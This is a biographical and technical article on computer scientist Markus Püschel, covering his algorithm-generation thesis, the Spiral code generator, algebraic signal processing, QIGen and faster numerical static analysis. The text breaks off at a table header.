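# Markus Püschel: from generating fast code with Spiral to verifying neural networks

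## Education and career in Karlsruhe, Pittsburgh and Zurich

Markus Püschel is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich who specializes in making numerical software run fast. Much of his work concerns program generators that write fast numerical code from a mathematical description. In the late 2010s he also began publishing papers on verifying neural networks, which means trying to prove that a network behaves correctly on whole ranges of inputs, including ones nobody has tested.

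Static analysis, which means deriving facts about a program's behaviour without running it, connects Püschel's work on fast code with his work on verifying neural networks. A numerical analyser tracks, line by line, the values that variables can take and the relations between them, for instance that x never exceeds y + 3. It often stores these bounds in matrices and updates them at every step, which can take so long on a large program that the analysis is useless in practice. This is a performance problem, and Püschel had worked on such problems for years. The faster analysis must still be sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. Robustness certification extends the approach to neural networks, which means proving that a network gives the same label to every altered version of an input that an attacker may produce. Since a network computes mostly by multiplying matrices,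 analysing one also requires heavy numerical work.

Püschel has done almost all of his research with others. BibSLEIGH's *Markus Püschel*, an entry in a bibliography of software research, lists Gagandeep Singh, Martin Vechev and Timon Gehr, his co-authors on verification, alongside Franz Franchetti and James Hoe, who worked with him on code generation. The most common word stems in the entry's paper titles are "generat" and "fast".

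### Karlsruhe and the doctoral thesis

Püschel studied mathematics at the University of Karlsruhe and received his diploma in October 1995 under the number theorist Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt. He then moved to the computer science department as a research assistant. According to his CV, he spent the next three years on VERMEIL, a German government project to develop reliable control systems, and led it from April 1998. His doctoral adviser was Thomas Beth, who had connected the Fourier transform with group theory in a 1984 book. Püschel passed his oral examination on 6 May 1998, with Beth and Leopoldt as referees.

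The idea behind the program generators already appears in Püschel's thesis, *Konstruktive Darstellungstheorie und Algorithmengenerierung* ("Constructive representation theory and algorithm generation", 1998). In it, he set out to make a computer derive fast algorithms for signal processing by itself.

The algorithms in question compute linear transforms. A linear transform multiplies a signal, written as a vector, by a fixed matrix. In the best-known case, the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), the entry in row i and column j is ω^(ij), where ω is a primitive n-th root of unity and the numbering starts at 0. Multiplying by an n-by-n matrix in the obvious way takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that needs only on the order of n log n, which for a signal of 1,024 values means roughly ten thousand operations, up to a constant factor, where the obvious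 way takes a million. (Gauss had written the same algorithm down in 1805 and left it unpublished.)

The saving comes from writing the matrix as a product of sparse matrices, ones that consist mostly of zeros. The four-point DFT, for example, breaks into four simple steps:

- swap the second and third values;
- replace each neighbouring pair by its sum and its difference;
- multiply the last value by ω;
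- take sums and differences again, this time of values two places apart.

That takes eight additions or subtractions and one multiplication, while direct computation needs twelve additions plus the multiplications. Every such factorization is a fast algorithm, and by the 1990s people had found many of them by hand, working on one transform at a time.

Beth's group looked for a general source of factorizations and found it in symmetry. Take the DFT matrix and replace every row by the one below it, with the first row moving into last place. The result is the old matrix with each column j multiplied by ω^j, because ω^((i+1)j) = ω^(ij) · ω^j. Shuffling the rows thus has the same effect as rescaling the columns. A doctoral student of the early 1990s, Torsten Minkwitz, turned this observation into a definition. A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix to each element of the group,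 in such a way that products of elements go over into products of matrices. A matrix M has the symmetry (φ, ψ) if φ and ψ are representations of the same group and

φ(g) · M = M · ψ(g) for every element g of the group.

From a symmetry one gets a factorization in three steps:

1. Find a suitable symmetry (φ, ψ) of M.
2. Find matrices A and C that split φ and ψ into their smallest components, and find them already in the form of products of sparse matrices.
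3. Compute B = A⁻¹ · M · C. A standard theorem, Schur's lemma, guarantees that B has non-zero entries only in blocks along the diagonal.

Then M = A · B · C⁻¹, and all the factors are sparse. For the DFT, this procedure gives back the Cooley–Tukey algorithm.

Minkwitz had found the symmetry of a cosine transform by hand and had only sketched how to carry out the second step. Sebastian Egner, a colleague of Püschel's in Karlsruhe, wrote a thesis in 1997 on the first step, the search for symmetries. Püschel worked on the second step and added a procedure to search for one more type of symmetry.

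The textbooks gave Püschel almost no help, although mathematicians regarded the theory as largely finished. They treat two representations as the same if a change of basis turns one into the other, and they seldom write down the change of basis. Püschel needed it to generate algorithms, because the change-of-basis matrix, in factored form, is the fast algorithm. He therefore reworked a good part of the theory so that every theorem holds with strict equality and gives the matrix explicitly, which is what "constructive" means in the title. He used these results to build an algorithm that splits a large class of monomial representations, whose matrices have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column.

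He and Egner also wrote AREP, a software package for the algebra system GAP. AREP stores a large matrix as an expression, such as a product of two smaller matrices, and multiplies it out only on request. This keeps the structure that makes an algorithm fast available to the program.

Püschel tried the finished system on the DFT, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, several cosine transforms and the Haar transform, and it found a substantial factorization for each. On a 150 MHz Sun workstation, it factored the five-point DFT in 0.2 seconds and the eight-point Haar transform in about 20 seconds. Two eight-point cosine transforms, the DCT-IV and the DCT-III, took 1.4 and 10.5 seconds. Transposing the DCT-III factorization gives one for the DCT-II, which the JPEG image format uses.

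These are very small cases, and the factorizations were mostly already in the literature. Except for the DFT, where proofs existed, Püschel got his catalogue of symmetries by examining small sizes and extrapolating. The thesis is therefore good evidence that a program can derive such algorithms from scratch, but it gives no evidence that a program can find better ones than experts have. Püschel wrote that the generated algorithms were "certainly" not optimal, partly because some fast algorithms are not products of sparse matrices and partly because the method misses small tricks that save a few multiplications. The number of arithmetic operations they required did grow at the same rate as for the fastest known algorithms.

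He also cautioned in the thesis that an algorithm's real speed depends heavily on the machine. He did not pursue the problem there, but addressed it in Spiral, the program generator he built next with his American colleagues.

### Drexel and Carnegie Mellon

In November 1998 Püschel moved to the United States as a postdoctoral researcher, working jointly in the mathematics and computer science department of Drexel University in Philadelphia and in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He continued to present the work from his thesis. In a talk abstract that lists both affiliations and spells his name Pueschel, he described how to derive fast transforms from symmetry and claimed that this opened a new area of research. The funding came from a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The name Spiral is made from letters in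 the project's long title.

He stayed at Carnegie Mellon for almost twelve years. His postdoctoral post ended in August 2000, and he moved to the research track the next month as a research assistant professor, becoming an associate research professor in July 2005. Such posts usually depend on outside grants, and Püschel's CV lists many, from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and Intel, which paid for work on generating code for its own mathematical library. He became a full professor in July 2009.

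In 2005, the Vienna University of Technology awarded Püschel the habilitation in applied computer science and the title of Privatdozent. The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate that universities in German-speaking countries traditionally require of their professors. Püschel was able to earn it while staying in Pittsburgh. He had been a consultant since 2001 to AURORA, a Viennese project on numerical software for high-performance computers.

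By then his research had two strands, the engineering of Spiral and a more abstract algebraic theory of signal processing. He gave invited talks on the theory at MIT, EPFL in Lausanne and elsewhere between 2005 and 2007. In 2006 Carnegie Mellon's College of Engineering gave its outstanding research award jointly to him and José Moura, the signal processing researcher who worked with him on both strands. In 2007 he gave three keynotes titled "Can We Teach Computers To Write Fast Libraries?". In 2009 the student society Eta Kappa Nu honoured his teaching, and he co-founded SpiralGen, a company to commercialise Spiral.

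### ETH Zurich

The ETH Board appointed Püschel full professor of informatics in the summer of 2010, and he started in September. On 30 June, the Swiss high-performance computing community hpc-ch published a notice whose headline, *ETH Board appoints new professor to strengthen the collaboration with CSCS*, gives the reason. His mixture of mathematics, computer science and engineering was expected to bring the department and CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, closer together. So ETH presented him as a performance specialist. The notice contains nothing about program analysis or verification.

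A supercomputing centre might want Püschel for his work on making code run faster. In the abstract of *Automatic Performance Programming?*, a talk at SPLASH, a large programming conference, Püschel (2011) put the penalty for straightforward, untuned code at "typically a factor of 10, 100, or even more". This is his own rule of thumb for numerical programs, not a measurement across software in general. He blamed compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, because they lack knowledge of the mathematics behind the code and cannot efficiently search the many possible ways of rearranging it. Programmers who tune by hand get fast code, but it is long and unreadable, and they must tune it again for every new machine. Processor clock speeds had also stopped rising, so waiting for better hardware no longer helped much. Püschel proposed generating the code instead, with Spiral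 as the working example.

Püschel spent a good part of his first years in Zurich on administration. He became associate head of the computer science department in April 2011 and was its head from August 2013 to July 2016. He writes in his CV that he initiated "a major faculty growth program" as head, but doesn't give the number of new professorships.

In his CV, Püschel also describes himself as co-founder of the Swiss Data Science Center and its academic co-director in 2015 and 2016. The centre is a joint venture of ETH and EPFL that helps researchers in other fields, from personalised health to environmental science, to work with data. Those dates put his role in the preparatory phase. The centre officially opened in Bern with Olivier Verscheure as executive director, according to EPFL's announcement *Switzerland Launches a National Center for Data Science*, dated 6 February on the centre's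 site (Dupré, 2017). It has had the status of a national research infrastructure since 2025, according to *The biggest mistake is assuming your company has nothing to do with AI*, an interview on kmu.admin.ch, the Swiss government's portal for small businesses.

Püschel moved towards program analysis in the same years. From October 2015 to September 2018 he co-led "Making Program Analysis Fast", a project funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, and he was also collaborating with Martin Vechev, a colleague at ETH. His committee work also reflects this shift. Before 2019 he mostly reviewed for conferences on signal processing, compilers and parallel computing. In 2019 and 2021 he reviewed for PLDI, one of the leading conferences on programming languages, which also covers static analysis. He remained active in the older fields, and in 2022 he served on the programme committees of a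 signal processing conference and a code generation conference.

Almost all of Püschel's honours are for his teaching or for work in his earlier fields. In 2015 he received the Golden Owl, a teaching prize that the ETH student association gives to one lecturer per department each year, according to Eawag's *Golden Owl of the VSETH for Martin Ackermann* (2015). He shares in six best-paper awards from 2006 to 2015, none of them from a conference or journal on verification. The IEEE, the international engineers' association, made him a Fellow as of 1 January 2020, a grade it confers each year on at most one in a thousand of its voting members. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *37 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* (2020) gives the official reason as his "contributions to the implementation of signal processing techniques". By then he had co-authored several papers on certifying neural networks.

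As of 2026, Püschel is still a professor of computer science at ETH and has adjunct status at Carnegie Mellon. His profile for the 2026 conference on code generation and optimization in Sydney (CGO, *Markus Püschel*) lists program generation and software performance first among his research interests. Program analysis is third, ahead of signal processing, hardware design and theory. Neural networks are not listed separately.

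## Spiral and the algebra behind fast signal transforms

In his thesis, Püschel counted arithmetic operations but did not address actual speed. On a modern processor, the operation count is a poor guide to speed. In the encyclopedia article *Spiral*, Püschel, Franchetti and Voronenko compared four programs for the DFT on a four-core Intel Core i7. All four used a fast Fourier transform (FFT), the general name for fast DFT algorithms such as Cooley and Tukey's, and did roughly the same amount of arithmetic. Yet the fastest ran 12 to 35 times as fast as the slowest, a routine from the textbook *Numerical Recipes*.

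Most of the gap comes from how a program uses the hardware. Keeping data in the cache, the small fast memory close to the processor, and computing constants in advance gave a speedup of about a factor of 5. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, gave another factor of 3, and using all four cores gave a further factor of 3 on large inputs. Püschel, Moura and colleagues (2005) estimate in *SPIRAL* that fetching a value missing from the cache takes as long as 10 to 100 multiplications, so an algorithm that saves a few multiplications but jumps around in memory is much slower.

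Experts must redo such tuning for every new processor, although the underlying mathematics changes far more slowly. Spiral therefore stores the mathematical knowledge once and uses it to generate new code for each machine.

### From a matrix to a program

Spiral works in a loop:

1. The user names a transform and a size, for example the DFT of 1,024 points. Spiral treats it as a matrix.
2. Breakdown rules replace the matrix with a product of sparse matrices that contain smaller transforms. Spiral applies the rules until no transform is left to expand. The result is a formula, and each formula is one algorithm.
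3. Rewriting rules reshape the formula to suit the vector units, cores or other hardware of the target machine.
4. Spiral's own compiler translates the formula into C or Fortran and tidies up the code. An ordinary compiler then produces the executable program.
5. Spiral times the program on the target machine and uses the result to decide which formula to try next.

The best-known breakdown rule is the Cooley–Tukey algorithm. For a DFT of size n = km it reads

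DFT_n = (DFT_k ⊗ I_m) · T · (I_k ⊗ DFT_m) · L.

Here I_m is the m-by-m identity matrix, and the tensor product A ⊗ B replaces every entry a of the matrix A with the block a·B. For k = m = 2, the rule becomes DFT4 = (DFT2 ⊗ I2) T (I2 ⊗ DFT2) L, whose four factors are the four steps of the four-point DFT described earlier. When this product is applied to a signal such as (1, 2, 3, 4), the rightmost matrix acts first.

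- L reorders the values, taking every second one: (1, 3, 2, 4).
- I2 ⊗ DFT2 consists of two copies of DFT2 along the diagonal. DFT2 turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), so the neighbouring pairs become (4, −2, 6, −2).
- T is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1 and −i. It changes only the last value: (4, −2, 6, 2i).
- DFT2 ⊗ I2 takes sums and differences of values two places apart: (10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i), which is the DFT of the signal.

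The two tensor products each use four complex additions or subtractions, for a total of eight, compared with twelve for direct computation. Multiplying by −i requires almost no computation, because it only swaps the real and imaginary parts and flips a sign.

For larger sizes, the rule can be applied in more than one way. Sixteen points can be split as 2 × 8, 4 × 4 or 8 × 2, and the pieces can be split again. For 2^ℓ points, this rule alone yields on the order of 5^ℓ/ℓ^(3/2) algorithms, all with roughly the same operation count. According to the encyclopedia article, Spiral has about 200 rules for some 40 transforms. Even for a cosine transform of size 64, the 2005 version of Spiral reported more than 10^19 possible implementations.

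The tensor notation also makes the parallelism visible. In I ⊗ A, separate copies of A work on separate blocks of data, so each core can take one. In A ⊗ I, the matrix A works on whole groups of numbers at once, which suits vector instructions. The identity

I_n ⊗ A_m = L (A_m ⊗ I_n) L′,

where L and L′ are reorderings, converts one form into the other. A compiler looking at finished C code has lost this structure and would have to rediscover it.

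Reorderings can slow a program down. Suppose four cores split eight values between them, each computing one DFT2 on two values, and the cache moves values in blocks of two. Without a reordering, every core has a block to itself. If the formula first applies a reordering that pairs value 1 with value 5 and value 2 with value 6, two cores need the same block and slow each other down. Spiral rewrites the formula until its reorderings move only whole blocks between cores. A related extension of the formula language represents loops explicitly, so that Spiral can merge a reordering with the computation that follows it and avoid an extra pass through the data.

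Every rewriting step is a mathematical identity, so Franchetti, Low and colleagues (2018) argue in *SPIRAL* that the generated program provably matches its specification. The identities hold in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make two equivalent formulas give slightly different results.

Spiral cannot time 10^19 programs, so it usually searches with dynamic programming, which finds fast code for small transforms and reuses it inside larger ones. Püschel and his co-authors also tried machine learning on the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the DFT whose matrix contains only 1 and −1. They timed formulas of a single size, 2^16, and trained a model to predict the running time of each part of a formula. The model then generated formulas for sizes from 2^13 to 2^20. On both a Pentium and a Sun machine, the fastest formula they knew of was always among the first 50 it produced.

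### Speed against hand-written libraries

In the 2005 paper, Püschel and colleagues tested whether the choice of formula affects speed by generating 10,000 random formulas for a cosine transform of size 32 and running them on a Pentium 4. The operation counts differed by less than 10%, but the running times differed by about a factor of 2, and the formulas with the fewest operations produced both the fastest and the slowest programs. For 20,000 formulas for a DFT of 65,536 points, the running times differed by about a factor of 5. Spiral had already optimized the code for all of these formulas, so the differences come from the algorithms' structure.

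Tuning for one machine does not carry over well to the next. Code that Spiral had tuned for a Pentium III ran up to 50% slower on a Pentium 4 than code tuned for the Pentium 4.

On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, Spiral's vector code for the DFT was about three times as fast as the best code without vector instructions. It was roughly as fast as Intel's own libraries, MKL 6.1 and IPP 4.0, and FFTW 3.0.1, a free library that also tunes itself by search. Spiral was fastest on transforms small enough to fit in the innermost cache, up to about 256 points in single precision. Intel's libraries were fastest on mid-sized transforms, and FFTW held up best on the largest.

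For the DFT alone, Spiral's much broader search brought no clear advantage over FFTW, which searches only algorithms that its developers selected from experience. Spiral's strength was that it applied the same method to dozens of transforms, many of which had no well-tuned library. The table gives further comparisons from Püschel and colleagues (2005) and Franchetti and colleagues (2018).

| Year | Machine | Task | Baseline | Result for Spiral |
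|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Pentium 4, 3 GHz | Cosine transform (DCT-II), sizes 4 to 64 | Intel IPP 4.0 | About 2 times as fast |
| 2005 | iPAQ pocket computer | DFT in fixed-point arithmetic | Intel IPP 3.0 | Up to 4 times as fast |
| 2018 | ARM A57, 1.1 GHz | Small DFTs | FFTW | Slightly faster |
| 2018 | Nvidia GTX 480 graphics card | Batches of DFTs | Nvidia's CUFFT (CUDA 4.0) | About level at most sizes |
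| 2018 | Intel Kaby Lake 7700K | Three-dimensional DFTs, 512³ to 1,024³ | MKL 2017.0, FFTW 3.3.6 | 80–90% of the limit set by memory bandwidth, against at most 47% |
| 2018 | BlueGene/P supercomputer, 128,000 cores | One very large DFT | Winning 2008 HPC Challenge entry on the same machine | 6.4 against 5 trillion operations per second |

Franchetti and colleagues describe the Kaby Lake result as an almost threefold advantage, but their percentages imply a little under twofold over the rival libraries' best performance. The Spiral team ran most of these comparisons itself, against the library versions available at the time. The comparisons are good evidence that generated code could match expert code when it appeared, but they don't show how it compares with today's libraries.

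### The team, Intel and SpiralGen

Spiral was a group effort from the start, and the 2005 overview has thirteen authors. José Moura brought expertise in signal processing, David Padua in compilers, and Manuela Veloso and her student Bryan Singer in machine learning. Jeremy Johnson of Drexel had worked earlier on describing FFTs by matrix formulas and mapping them to different computers, and Spiral builds on that method. The name stands for "Signal Processing Implementation Research for Adaptable Libraries". Read backwards, the letters stand for "Louis Auslander's Remarkable Ideas for Processing Signals", in honour of the mathematician whose conversations with several of the founders preceded the project.

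Franz Franchetti, who took his doctorate in Vienna in 2003, worked on code for vector units and multiple cores. The 2005 system could generate code for only one fixed transform size at a time. In 2008 Yevgen Voronenko showed how to work out automatically which set of functions must call one another so that a library can handle any size. James Hoe and Peter Milder extended the approach to circuit designs.

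Intel's use of the generated code is probably the best outside evidence for Spiral, since Intel employs its own experts to tune such libraries. In his slides *Program Synthesis For Performance*, Püschel (2011) listed 3,984 generated C functions, about a million lines of code, for version 6.0 of Intel's IPP library. He credited them to SpiralGen, the company he co-founded in 2009. Intel's MKL and a library from Mercury, a maker of signal processing computers, also contain generated code.

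The method works best on a narrow class of problems. The project's home page, SPIRAL, claims "complete automation" only for linear transforms on standard multicore processors. For other problems, someone must first find a recursive description, encode it as rules and expose all the choices a programmer would have. Franchetti and colleagues call this potentially "a hard research problem" even for well-understood mathematics. They extended Spiral to radar imaging, radio decoders and robot control, but each extension took considerable effort, and some worked on only one type of machine. Adding a new hardware feature was usually easier than adding a new kind of computation.

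The formula language also has no natural way to state that an input matrix is symmetric, because it describes operations without naming their inputs. Using that symmetry can save much of the work. Researchers therefore built LGen, a separate generator for small matrix computations that keeps Spiral's method but uses ordinary matrix notation. On an Intel Sandy Bridge processor, LGen's code for updating a small symmetric matrix ran 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as MKL.

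Spiral stayed at Carnegie Mellon when Püschel left for Zurich. Franchetti, now a professor there, was first and corresponding author of the 2018 overview and has become the project's main representative. According to slides from Carnegie Mellon (2019), a first version of Spiral is available as open source, and SpiralGen sells commercial support. Franchetti's group has also used Spiral to generate code for FFTX, a planned successor to FFTW for the largest supercomputers. According to the group's slides, FFTW had received only minor updates since 2004 and did not support graphics processors.

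### Filters, signals and polynomials

Spiral can only combine the rules it is given, which people had to find first. Püschel estimates in his slides that the rules condense about a hundred journal papers. Most of those papers derived their algorithms by long manipulations of sines and cosines, which did not show why an algorithm existed or whether others remained to be found. From the mid-2000s, Püschel and Moura offered a general explanation in *Algebraic Signal Processing Theory*.

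They start from filters. A filter, such as one that smooths a recording, combines shifted copies of a signal. One can add two filters, multiply a filter by a number, or multiply two filters by running one after the other. These operations make the set of filters an algebra. The signals form a module over this algebra, which means that one can add signals and that every filter turns a signal into another signal. A "signal model" consists of the algebra, the module and a rule for writing a list of numbers as an element of the module.

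A finite signal of n values can be represented as a polynomial. The list (s0, s1, …) becomes s0 + s1x + …, and multiplying by x shifts every value one place along. Computing modulo xⁿ − 1, which means replacing xⁿ with 1, returns the last value to the front instead of pushing it past the end.

A Fourier transform splits this module into its smallest parts, and a filter multiplies each part by a single number. For example, signals of length 2 correspond to polynomials s0 + s1x modulo x² − 1. Because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), the module splits in two. Setting x = 1 gives s0 + s1, and setting x = −1 gives s0 − s1. These two values are the signal's DFT of size 2.

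Filtering becomes simpler after the split. Applying the filter h0 + h1x to the original signal mixes all the values and gives (h0s0 + h1s1) + (h0s1 + h1s0)x. In the split form, the filter just multiplies s0 + s1 by h0 + h1 and s0 − s1 by h0 − h1.

Fast algorithms come from splitting in stages. For length 4, inserting the four roots of x⁴ − 1 directly takes twelve additions. A staged algorithm first factors x⁴ − 1 as (x² − 1)(x² + 1). Replacing x² with 1 leaves (s0 + s2) + (s1 + s3)x, and replacing it with −1 leaves (s0 − s2) + (s1 − s3)x, which together take four additions or subtractions. Inserting 1 and −1 into the first result and i and −i into the second takes another four. The total is eight, as in the matrix formula, but the steps come in the opposite order because this algorithm is the transpose of the one above.

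All of this was already known for the DFT. Auslander, Ephraim Feig and Shmuel Winograd had explained its fast algorithm with polynomials, and Püschel's doctoral adviser Beth had done so with groups. Püschel and Moura extended the idea to other transforms by changing what "shift" means. An ordinary shift moves a value one step forward in time. Along a line in space, such as a row of pixels, neither direction is special, so they defined a shift that replaces a point with the average of its two neighbours. This replaces the powers of x with Chebyshev polynomials Tₙ, which satisfy x·Tₙ = ½(Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ₊₁). The Fourier transforms for these models are the 16 types of discrete cosine and sine transform, including the one in JPEG.

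Their companion paper on fast algorithms, which shares the main title *Algebraic Signal Processing Theory*, applies staged splitting to all 16. For example, T₂ₘ = 2Tₘ² − 1 factors into 2(Tₘ − cos π/4)(Tₘ − cos 3π/4), so a cosine transform of type III and size 2m breaks into two transforms of size m, one for each factor. The same step appears among Spiral's rules in Püschel's 2011 slides. Püschel and Moura say that most of the algorithms in the paper were new. They left out several known families, including algorithms for prime sizes. They checked every formula at several sizes using Spiral, which had incorporated a version of AREP, the software from Püschel's thesis.

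### Language models and causal graphs

Püschel later returned to code generation, this time for large language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer must read all of the model's weights. On an ordinary processor, moving the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Quantization reduces the amount of data moved by storing each weight in 2, 3 or 4 bits instead of 32, but programmers then need new low-level code for every format and processor. *QIGen* (Pegolotti, Frantar and colleagues, 2023), with Püschel as the last author, describes a way to generate this code automatically.

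QIGen is not an extension of Spiral. It handles one operation, multiplying a vector by a matrix of compressed weights, so it has no need for breakdown rules. It shares the practice of fitting generated code to a machine by combining a model of the hardware with search. The generator cuts the matrix into blocks of m rows and t columns and chooses the largest blocks that satisfy

32m + b·m·t + 32t ≤ γ,

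where b is the number of bits per weight and γ is the size of the innermost cache in bits. The three terms are the space for the inputs, the weights and the outputs. Inside each block, a short search finds smaller pieces that fit into the processor's vector registers.

The team tested the code on Meta's LLaMA models with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742, against the popular open-source program llama.cpp. For the model with 13 billion parameters, QIGen produced up to 2.6 times as many tokens per second. The comparison somewhat favored QIGen, because its fastest version used one scaling factor for a whole column of weights, while llama.cpp used the equivalent of one for every 32 weights, which is slower but more accurate. With grouped weights, QIGen was about twice as fast, but on the 30-billion-parameter model it was slower than llama.cpp for groups of 16 and 32. Pegolotti and colleagues blamed this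 on simplifying assumptions in their block-size model.

The algebraic work also led to research on data on directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of one-way links that form no loops. Researchers often use them to represent causes and effects. The usual way to define a Fourier transform on a graph relies on the eigenvectors of the matrix that lists its links. This fails on directed acyclic graphs because, without loops, all the eigenvalues are zero. In *Causal Fourier Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs and Posets* (2022), Püschel and his co-authors defined filters and a Fourier transform for these graphs, with a signal's causes as its spectrum.

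One of their examples is pollution in a river network. Suppose three cities lie along a river and half of the pollution at each reaches the next. If only the first city pollutes, with 8 units, the measurements are 8, 4 and 2. Subtracting half of the upstream value from each measurement leaves 8, 0 and 0. This is the signal's spectrum, and it has one non-zero entry because the pollution has one source. When a spectrum has few non-zero entries, it may be possible to reconstruct the whole signal from a few measurements.

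*Learning DAGs from Data with Few Root Causes* (2023) also tries to recover an unknown graph from the data. Its method, SparseRC, assumes that only a few nodes in each data set introduce values of their own and that all other values result from these through the links. Under this and some milder conditions, the data determine the graph, and SparseRC recovered graphs with up to thousands of nodes. Whether real data have so few causes depends on the field. It is encouraging that a team using SparseRC was among the three winners of the CausalBench challenge, a competition to infer which genes influence one another from measurements of single cells.

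## Faster program analysis with Martin Vechev and Gagandeep Singh

Püschel worked on program analysis with Martin Vechev and Gagandeep Singh, a doctoral student he and Vechev co-advised. Singh came to ETH for a master's degree in 2012 and began the doctorate in November 2014, according to *Gagandeep Singh*, a profile on the site of Illinois CS, Singh's current department. Vechev advised on programming languages and formal methods, and Püschel on the design of high-performance algorithms, as Seidlitz (2021) writes in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*.

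In June 2015, seven months into his doctorate, Singh presented *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast* at PLDI with Püschel and Vechev. The Swiss National Science Foundation project "Making Program Analysis Fast" started that October. Its title is nearly the same, so the grant probably continued work already under way. ETH's library record for Singh's thesis, *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning* (Singh, 2020), names the project as a funder and lists Patrick Cousot as a supervisor alongside Vechev and Püschel. In the 1970s, Patrick and Radhia Cousot founded the theory that all of this work is based on.

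### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

That theory is abstract interpretation. A program can run in infinitely many ways, so an analyser cannot follow each run. Instead, it keeps one simple set of values for each line of the program that includes every value that can occur there. If x lies between 0 and 10 before the statement x := x + 1, it lies between 1 and 11 afterwards. An abstract domain is a family of such sets and the operations on them, and an abstract transformer is the rule for updating a set after one program step.

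Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser uses a "join" to compute one set that covers both. To make sure the analysis of a loop ends, it also uses "widening", which drops any bound that keeps growing from one round to the next.

The sets may contain values that never occur. These extra values can cause false alarms, but they can't hide a bug, so the analysis is sound. A more precise domain causes fewer false alarms but usually makes the analysis slower.

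Intervals, which store a lower and an upper bound for each variable, need the least computation of the common domains. Miné (2006) shows their limits with a short loop in *The octagon abstract domain*. X starts at 10 and Y at 0. While X is at least 0, each iteration lowers X by 1 and may raise Y by 1. When the loop ends, X is −1 and Y is at most 11. Intervals cannot prove the bound on Y because they record nothing about how Y depends on X.

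Octagons can. They allow constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, with at most two variables in each. Here the useful constraint is X + Y ≤ 10, which is true at the start and stays true in every round. Together with X = −1, it gives Y ≤ 11. (With two variables, such constraints draw a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name.)

Polyhedra allow any number of variables and any coefficients. Singh, Püschel and Vechev's slides for *Fast Polyhedra Abstract Domain* use a program that sets y to either 2x − 1 or 2x − 2 and then checks that y ≤ 2x. The check always succeeds, but an analysis using octagons can't prove it because an octagon constraint can't contain both 2x and y.

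For n variables, an octagon takes memory on the order of n², and its slowest operation takes time on the order of n³. Polyhedra can take exponential time and memory. Octagons were therefore the practical compromise, and Miné reports that they were key to proving the absence of run-time errors in Airbus flight control software. But an operation that takes cubic time is still slow when a program has hundreds of variables.

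### Splitting the octagon

An analyser usually stores an octagon over n variables as a 2n × 2n matrix, with a row and a column for each variable and for its negative. This turns every constraint into a bound on a difference. For example, x + y ≤ 5 becomes x − (−y) ≤ 5, and the analyser writes 5 into the matching cell. A cell with ∞ means there is no bound.

The operation that takes cubic time is closure, which fills in the constraints that follow from others. It derives y ≤ 1 from y − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, and x + y ≤ 2 from x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. Without closure, joins can lose precision. Suppose one branch leaves y − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, and the other leaves only y ≤ 1. Then y is at most 1 on both branches, but only the second matrix contains that bound. A join keeps the larger of the two numbers in each cell, so it would replace the bound with ∞ unless the analyser closes the first matrix beforehand.

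Most of closure is a well-known calculation, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map. For every choice of i, j and k, it performs the update

O_ij = min(O_ij, O_ik + O_kj).

Adding a bound on one difference to a bound on the next gives a bound on their sum. A second step, called strengthening, combines the bounds on single variables, as in the derivation of x + y ≤ 2. Analysers repeat closure often, and one test program in the 2015 paper required it 24,170 times.

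Singh and colleagues reduced the work mainly by splitting the variables into groups with no constraints between them. If constraints link u with x and x with z, then u, x and z form a group. A variable v that has only bounds of its own is a group by itself. Because no route connects two groups, the analyser can run the route-finding step on each group separately.

For 100 variables in ten groups of ten, for example, the cubic term falls a hundredfold, from 100³ (1,000,000) for the whole matrix to 10 × 10³ (10,000) for the groups.

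Earlier analysers also grouped variables, but they fixed the groups before the analysis, for instance by putting variables together if they appeared in the same statement. If variables in different groups became related later, the analyser lost the relation. The 2015 method, an "online decomposition", updates the groups during the analysis. It merges two groups if strengthening links them. To save time, it sometimes keeps a group larger than necessary, which requires some extra arithmetic but loses no precision. It recomputes the exact groups during closure, where the extra work hardly matters. When most of the matrix's cells fill up, the program stops splitting the matrix and treats it as a whole.

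### Borrowing from linear algebra

For full matrices, Singh and colleagues reduced the number of operations needed for closure from about 16n³ in APRON, a widely used library of abstract domains, to about 8n³. They did this by handling each variable and its negative in the same pass.

They took the remaining techniques from high-performance linear algebra, including vectorization, locality of reference and scalar replacement. Spiral's code also relies on vector instructions and careful use of the cache. To improve locality in closure, the program copies two columns of the matrix into a separate array before it updates the rest, so the inner loop reads neighbouring memory locations instead of jumping from row to row. Scalar replacement keeps values in the processor's registers when the program will soon need them again.

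This part of the method probably reflects Püschel's background, but that is an inference, because the authors did not say who contributed what. In 2006 Püschel published a paper with Sung-Chul Han and Franz Franchetti on generating fast programs for the shortest-route problem, the calculation at the core of closure. The 2015 paper cites it as the earlier application of these techniques to Floyd–Warshall. Seidlitz's account of how the two advisers divided their roles also supports this inference.

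Without splitting, the team's vectorized and tuned version of Floyd–Warshall ran about 6 to 8 times as fast as APRON's closure. The complete method was often around 20 times as fast as APRON, and on some programs more than 600 times. Splitting accounts for the largest speedups. In one program, the matrices were full until widening emptied them halfway through. From then on, closure with splitting was more than 1,000 times as fast as the tuned version without it.

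### What the speedups meant in practice

Singh and colleagues put their code into APRON without changing its interface, so that existing analysers could use it directly. They tested it with four published analysers on 17 programs. Octagon operations ran up to 146 times as fast, with speedups of more than 10 times on nine programs and at least 2.7 times on all of them. Whole analyses ran up to 18.7 times as fast, but the median speedup was 2.7 times, and the analyses of four programs ran no faster.

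| Program | Analyser | Time with APRON | Share spent on octagons | Time with the new code | Overall speedup |
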